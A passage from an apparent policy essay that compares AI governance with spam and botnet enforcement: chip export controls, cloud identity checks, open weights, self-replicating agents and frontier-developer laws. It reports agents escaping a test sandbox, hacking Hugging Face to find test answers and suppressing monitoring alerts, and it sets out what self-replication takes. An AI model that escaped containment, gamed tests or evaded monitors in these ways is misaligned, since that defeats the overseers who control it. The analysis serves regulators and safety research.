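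Chinese developers preferred foreign chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) found that of 22 notable models developed only in China, two had been trained on Chinese chips. This suggests that stricter export controls would have hurt Chinese developers, but also that they were getting foreign chips, whether by buying them before the rules tightened, buying weaker versions legally, renting them or smuggling them.

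The evidence is stronger for controls on chipmaking equipment than for controls on finished chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The company that makes Huawei's chips can't buy the most advanced printing machines, and Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much usable memory as China produces that year would raise it to only about 11 percent. These are forecasts, and China might have trailed even without the controls, but they fit the argument that controls work better on things that are hard to replace. A chip factory needs many rare machines that work together, and only a handful of companies could want those machines, while a server fits in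 a crate and has many possible buyers.

The United States has also changed its own rules often. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence to export the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. It relaxed that restriction in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip. In December the United States decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the resulting rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so these exports could supply more computing power than smugglers had supplied by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's central estimate. The decision may also have reduced smuggling, since a buyer with a legal supplier has less reason to pay double, but a fall in smuggling for that reason would not be a success for enforcement.

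### Renting chips abroad

A company can use chips without owning them. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models in data centres there and take the models home. Renting chips this way was generally legal at the time, and customs checks for smuggled chips would have found nothing because the chips stayed in Malaysia.

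The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which the Commerce Department put into force on 19 November 2026, is meant to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department considers diversion likely, though American companies operating there are largely exempt.

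Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than a leading developer uses for training.

A customer could try to stay under the limit by renting 700 chips from each of several data centres, much as Nuvei allegedly spread a scam's sales over several accounts. The rule adds up the capacity of data centres linked to work as one, but not that of unconnected companies. Splitting the work slows training, though, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange data, and slow connections leave them idle. Sastry and colleagues warn that large clusters will be harder to detect if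 developers learn to train well across many sites.

Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. It is too early to know how many will apply, how many will drop the customers, or whether those customers will find hosts that accept companies with hidden owners.

### Identity checks on cloud customers

Egan and Heim, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), propose that companies renting out large amounts of computing power be required to identify their customers, as banks have long had to do. The government would set a threshold high enough to exclude ordinary customers and adjust it as technology changed. Providers would verify the identities of customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers. One advantage over a ban on selling chips is that a provider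 can limit a customer's use or cut off access at any time, while a seller can do neither once the chip has shipped.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. No final version seems to have taken effect, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement in January 2025. The November 2026 rule brings back part of the idea, but whether it applies depends on where a customer's company is based. It doesn't affect a criminal who rents ten chips under a false name in a country outside the rule.

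Whether identity checks would work depends on whether cloud companies are more like the few banks that served spammers or the many hosts.

| | Banks that served spammers | Cheap hosting companies | Large cloud companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | 30 seen over about two years | Thousands | Five own 71 percent of AI computing power |
| Time to switch | Days or weeks | Hours | Probably hours for a few chips, much longer for thousands |
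| What the supplier can see | Every payment, with a code that may be false | Complaints, traffic and stored files | Who pays, how many chips and for how long, but not normally what they compute |

The five companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and Epoch AI's figure is for the end of 2025. They don't rent out everything they own. The other 29 percent comes to over six million H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI puts 660,000 at about 3 percent of the world's total, which makes the total about 22 million. Only some of that remainder is for rent, but a customer who wants 20 chips will have plenty of choice, while one who wants 50,000 in one place has to deal with a company that regulators know.

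Cloud companies therefore resemble the banks when it comes to large training runs, but are closer to the hosts when it comes to small-scale misuse. Identity checks on small customers could still make fraud more expensive, but the people who sold thousands of fraudulent AI accounts would presumably sell verified cloud accounts too.

Cloud companies are also worse placed than banks to recognise abuse. Researchers learned exactly what a spammer sold by making a test purchase. A cloud company can tell from how many chips a customer uses, and for how long, that the customer may be training a large model, but not what the model is for. It could inspect the customer's work, but many lawful customers would object because their data and code are commercial secrets.

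### Published weights

A model's weights are its trained parameters, stored in files. A takedown removes a server or account that an abuser depends on. A person running downloaded weights on their own machine needs neither, so enforcers could seize only the machine itself.

Sastry and colleagues rate trained models low on detectability and quantifiability, and medium on excludability because a developer can still keep the weights private. They compare the problem to the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Before publication, though, only a few developers hold the weights of the most capable models, so a rule about whether and when to publish can apply to those developers. The rule has to work the first time, because repeated enforcement can't undo a mistaken release.

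The best open-weight models are now some months behind the best closed ones. Restrictions on a closed model may therefore delay misuse by only about that long, until a model with similar abilities is available to download. The delay could still be useful if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses that the closed model can find. The delay may be longer for some abilities than for others, because models that are similar in general ability can differ greatly in a specialised field.

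Sites that host models can take down a file, require users to log in, or leave a model out of search results. They can also block exact copies by comparing a digital fingerprint of each upload with a list of fingerprints of banned files. But changing a single number in a file changes its fingerprint, so this check mostly stops people who aren't trying to avoid it. Users can also move a model to another site, as they did after Civitai's ban.

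The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 treated some model weights as an export. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Even if enforced, it could have affected only weights that were still private.

### AI agents that copy themselves

A person does not have to start each copy of a model. An AI agent is a model that can use a computer to carry out a task in many steps, and Sastry and colleagues mention the possibility that a future model could spread through networks like a computer worm.

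To copy itself to another computer, an agent would have to get hold of its own weights, pay for or break into a computer able to run them, and start a working copy there. *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested such steps separately. The best models could often rent a cloud server or copy weights from a poorly protected machine. They had more trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running if something went wrong. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the results are more useful as a list of obstacles than as a measure of what agents can do now. The tests also took place in controlled environments, where nobody was trying to stop the agent.

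Peer-to-peer botnets suggest what stopping such an agent might involve. Defenders beat Sality by cutting infected devices off from the operator, which left the malware in place but without new orders. An agent that plans for itself needs no orders, so isolating each copy would not stop it. It would be closer to Mozi, which spreads without an operator. Defenders would have to find and remove every copy, or at least remove copies faster than new ones appeared. Unlike Sality, an agent might also notice what defenders were doing and change its methods.

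The main reply is that a large model, unlike malware, can't run unnoticed on an old router. If a model has a trillion parameters at one byte each, its weights alone need about 1,000 gigabytes of fast memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least 13 chips, or in practice two servers with eight each. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, those 16 cost $768 a day. A thousand copies would cost $768,000 a day, whereas a spammer could buy a thousand infected home computers for $200 or less at the prices Levchenko and colleagues found.

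An agent could steal computing power instead, but owners of expensive chips have good reason to watch for unauthorized use. Sastry and colleagues expect that owners could detect intruders by monitoring energy and computing use, then easily expel them. Home routers are much harder to clean up because their owners rarely notice an infection.

The hardware requirement offers less protection against smaller models. A model with eight billion parameters needs about eight gigabytes at the same precision and can run on many gaming computers, which are far too numerous to monitor. Such models are much less capable today, but each generation of small models can do more than the last. An agent could also leave its weights behind and use stolen keys to send requests to a commercial model, as Storm-2139's customers did. The agent would then need very little hardware, but the company running the model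 could cut it off by cancelling the keys, provided the company could tell the agent's requests from everyone else's.

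## Rules on frontier AI developers

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so a rule about dangerous models is most likely to work if it applies to the developer before publication. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are few and well known, and most have offices, staff and customers in the United States or Europe. In this they resemble the few banks that served spammers. But researchers could identify a spammer's bank by ordering pills, while they can't find out whether a developer is following its own safety rules by making a test purchase.

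### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | What a large developer must do | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish the same documents; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | In force from 1 January 2027 |
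| Illinois's SB 315 | Publish similar documents; hire an independent auditor every year | Same as New York | In force from the start of 2027, audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Tell the European Commission about its most advanced models; assess and reduce their risks | 3 percent of worldwide turnover | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| White House accord | Form a safety team, hire an outside auditor, set internal standards | None | Voluntary, first deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

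SB 53 covers models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each company writes its own safety framework. According to Brookings, the framework must describe, among other things, the company's internal governance, protection of unreleased weights and plans for responding to incidents. California doesn't decide how much risk is acceptable, but the attorney general can seek a penalty if a company breaks its framework.

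In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, while waiting may expose people to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for later rules. The companies, which have most of the expertise, choose the precautions and disclose their reasons, and the state checks what they claim.

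New York requires the same frameworks and model reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator, and that office can write further rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. Illinois also requires audits, and the auditor and developer may have no financial interest in each other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The auditor must get unredacted documents, while the public gets a summary and a redacted report.

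The European rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test models, order changes and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). A company can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice". No fine or formal order against a developer under these powers seems to have become public.

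Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they have since accepted. Each company is to have a safety team, an outside auditor and a timetable for technical controls by the end of December. Minimum internal standards are due by the end of January, when the companies also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

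The American fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company that SB 53's main duties cover. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could owe up to $600 million under the EU Act. By Becker's reasoning, a developer that expected to lose $5 million in business by reporting an incident would gain by not reporting it, even if it were certain to pay a $1 million fine.

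### Missing documents and a hacked company

Outsiders have twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. In February 2026 a watchdog group complained about the release of a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had released its Astra models without risk assessments it had promised to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Anyone can check online whether a company has published a document, so such complaints take little effort to make.

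The most serious known incident happened in July 2026, during OpenAI's tests. Its AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California alleges about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. The agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

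OpenAI itself announced the attack, but SB 53 did not require it to report the attack to the state. California said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the incidents that count, such as a loss of control that causes injury or major property damage, or a model that deceptively evades its developer's safeguards. The attack seems to fit the second description, but the law counts such deception only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A rule with that threshold can leave out the near misses that would be most useful to a regulator.

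On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack under state unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Reports of the suit mention no claim under SB 53. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If 53 undisclosed incidents each counted as one violation per defendant, the penalties would total $265,000. A court could count violations differently, and the state is also seeking OpenAI's profits from the alleged practices and an order to change them, which could cost the company far more. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singles out one company for a problem every major developer has found (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes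 after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the claims.

Bonta also argues that OpenAI's public safety promises were deceptive. If that argument succeeds, voluntary promises such as those in the White House accord could become indirectly enforceable, because a company that secretly breaks them may have misled its customers.

There seems to be no public record of any penalty under SB 53 or of how many incident reports the state has received. The reports are exempt from public records requests. California must publish annual summaries from January 2027, but ZwillGen notes that these will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers won't be able to compare companies.

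### The June withdrawal

The fastest enforcement action against a developer relied on export control powers rather than any of these laws. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its Fable and Mythos models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use them. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models, presumably because it had no quick way to tell which users were American.

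The department first let the company serve selected partners, then lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable was available worldwide again the next day, 19 days after the order. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) links the order to fears that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

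Microsoft needed a court order, US marshals and raids in seven cities to disconnect the Rustock botnet. The Commerce Department needed only one letter to Anthropic, because the company has a lot to lose and ran the models on computers it could control. The letter would have achieved little if the models' weights had been public.

It is unknown whether the withdrawal prevented any harm. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time that the government had not published the order. An official later told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Without a public account of the danger, outsiders can't tell what had changed by 1 July. The disruption is easier to see, since every lawful customer lost access to both models for most of those 19 days.

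### Four kinds of rule and the six properties

The six properties need some adapting to fit frontier AI developers. Concentration refers to the number of developers. Costly replacement depends on whether an enforcer can take away something the developer can't quickly replace. The scores below are judgments based on how the rules work, because nobody has measured the rules' effects.

| Property | Publishing a framework | Reporting incidents | Independent audit | Approval before release |
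|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Costly replacement | Weak | Weak | Partial | Strong |
| Legal reach | Mostly strong | Mostly strong | Mostly strong | Mostly strong |
| Cheap detection | Strong for a missing document, weak for a broken promise | Weak | Partial | Strong for a release, weak for use inside the company |
| Incentive to comply | Partial | Weak | Partial | Strong |
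| Repeated enforcement | Strong | Partial | Partial | Strong until the weights are public |

It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework, but hard to check whether the company follows it. If a company promises to stop testing a model that tries to leave its test environment, outsiders can read the promise, but normally only employees will know whether anyone stopped the test. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, which may be the law's cheapest way to detect violations.

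Incident reporting scores worst because the regulator depends on the company that would suffer from the report. An attack on another company has a victim who may notice it, as Hugging Face did, but there is no such victim when a model disables its monitoring inside the developer's own network. A company's honest report may also be used against it. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own report, from early October, that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Prodigy had a similar problem in the 1990s, when its efforts to filter posts made it liable for them. A law could reduce the problem by punishing concealment much more heavily than the incident.

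An auditor can see what outsiders can't, but the developer chooses the auditor. If many firms offer audits, a developer that dislikes one firm's findings can hire a more lenient firm the next year, much as spammers changed registrars. Illinois's ban on financial interests helps only partly, because the auditor will still want to be hired again. California recently passed laws creating a registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organisations, which could make poor auditors easier to exclude. The Illinois audit also tests whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework can pass easily.

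Approval before release has the strongest scores because the developer earns nothing from a model it can't sell, and everyone can see when a new model goes on sale. The rule can therefore be enforced, but it may be unwise, because the approving agency would have to recognise dangerous models and might delay useful ones for months. Approval also wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents that carried it out were still in testing.

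### Which kind of actor a developer is

CAN-SPAM mainly affected companies that wanted to stay within the law. Leading retailers generally honoured opt-outs, while most spammers ignored the Act. Frontier developers look far more like the retailers, because they have large customers, known addresses and assets that a court can seize. Several, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

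But a retailer that honoured an opt-out lost only one address on a mailing list, whereas a safety rule could delay a developer by weeks in a race with its competitors. A company's record of following easy rules doesn't predict what it will do under that pressure. The better comparison may be Nuvei, another large, lawful company, which allegedly split a profitable client's sales to stay under a limit on chargebacks. A developer under similar pressure could choose a narrow definition of an incident, or run a risky test under a name that the framework doesn't cover. If California's figures are right, OpenAI disclosed at most a third of the incidents it knew about, although it may have had no legal duty to publish the others.

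A regulator could copy the FTC's test of 100 online merchants by listing every document a developer has promised for each model and checking which ones appeared on time. Because there are so few developers, it could check all of them instead of a sample. People who misuse models resemble spammers more than developers do, and a disclosure duty doesn't apply to them. It affects them only if it leads developers to build better safeguards.

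### Harms too rare to count

More fundamentally, the whole comparison may fail because the gravest harms that AI might cause, such as an engineered epidemic or a permanent loss of control over powerful systems, would be rare, hard to count and possibly irreversible. Spam arrives by the billion, researchers can count it, and people can live with what remains after enforcement. A measure that counts as a success against spam could therefore be nearly worthless against such harms.

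Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year, and a rule halves it. The chance of avoiding one for ten years is about 90 percent without the rule and 95 percent with it, so a decade with no catastrophe would be very poor evidence that the rule worked. By contrast, researchers studying booters needed only a few weeks of data to see attacks fall by a third.

Over 20 years, the same rule would reduce the chance of at least one catastrophe from 18 percent to about 10 percent. That is a large benefit, but few people would accept a remaining risk of 10 percent, whereas someone who gets half as much spam is better off. Temporary measures would lose even more of their value against catastrophes. An attack prevented during the six weeks after a seizure may never happen, but a catastrophe postponed by six weeks does almost as much damage when it comes. Enforcers could also learn from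 a failure against a botnet and try again, as police could when Emotet returned, but they would not have that chance after an irreversible disaster.

Regulators could count near misses and violations instead. If a developer lost control of its agents 80 times one year and 40 times the next, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the drop. The count would need a denominator, because 40 incidents in 1,000 tests is a worse record than 80 in 10,000. It would also need a fixed definition and independent checks, or a company could improve its figures by looking less carefully. Even a reliable count might not track the most important danger, since fewer escapes from test environments wouldn't necessarily make it harder for a criminal to get help with a weapon. Late reports and failed audits are easier to count, but they measure compliance rather than harm. By one estimate, compliance with CAN-SPAM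 rose during 2004, while most of the world's email was still spam.

Delay can also have lasting value if defenders use the time. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and a few vetted companies with early access can fix 200 a week. A 19-day delay would let them fix about 540 before anyone else had the model. Without early access, the same delay would achieve much less, because the defenders wouldn't know where to look. So the period in June when only selected partners could use Anthropic's models may have been more useful than the days when nobody could, depending on what the partners did with them.

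These replies answer only part of the objection. They give regulators something to measure and a reason to value some delays, but they don't show that a partial reduction in catastrophic risk is enough. The objection is strongest against fines imposed after a catastrophe, which come too late and might be more than the company could pay. The possibility of irreversible harm therefore favours rules that apply before a model can do damage. The record of spam enforcement can still help regulators judge whether a company could evade such a rule, even if it can't tell them how much the rule would improve safety.

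### Moving abroad

Strict rules might also push development into countries without them. Spammers moved from China's .cn domain to .ru when .cn names became harder to register, and DDoS attacks increased in countries that didn't enforce the cybercrime treaty. Moving is much harder for a frontier developer than for a spammer, because it would have to relocate or replace its specialists and data centres, and American chip controls limit where it could build new ones. A developer that left the United States would also still have to follow the EU's rules if it sold its models in the EU. SB 53 doesn't seem to have driven any frontier developer abroad, but its requirements are modest, so that is weak evidence about the effect of stricter laws.

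A strict rule is more likely to help existing foreign competitors. The best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the best American ones. An approval process that delayed every American model by three weeks would shorten that lead by three weeks in total, provided that developers could train the next model while they waited. A six-month process could eliminate the lead. Users who didn't want to wait could then download a foreign model of similar ability that no American agency had approved.

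A developer can also avoid a release rule without leaving the country, by keeping its best models for its own use. It would lose sales, but it could still use the models to write code and develop the next generation. SB 53 addresses this by requiring large developers to explain, in a published framework, how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. They must also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of those risks, according to the legislative digest published by CalMatters. In November 2026 California published recommendations, not yet law, that go much further. They would require independent testing during training and development as well as after release, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California,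 2026). The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. To enforce that limit, inspectors would have to know what a company's models were doing on its own computers.
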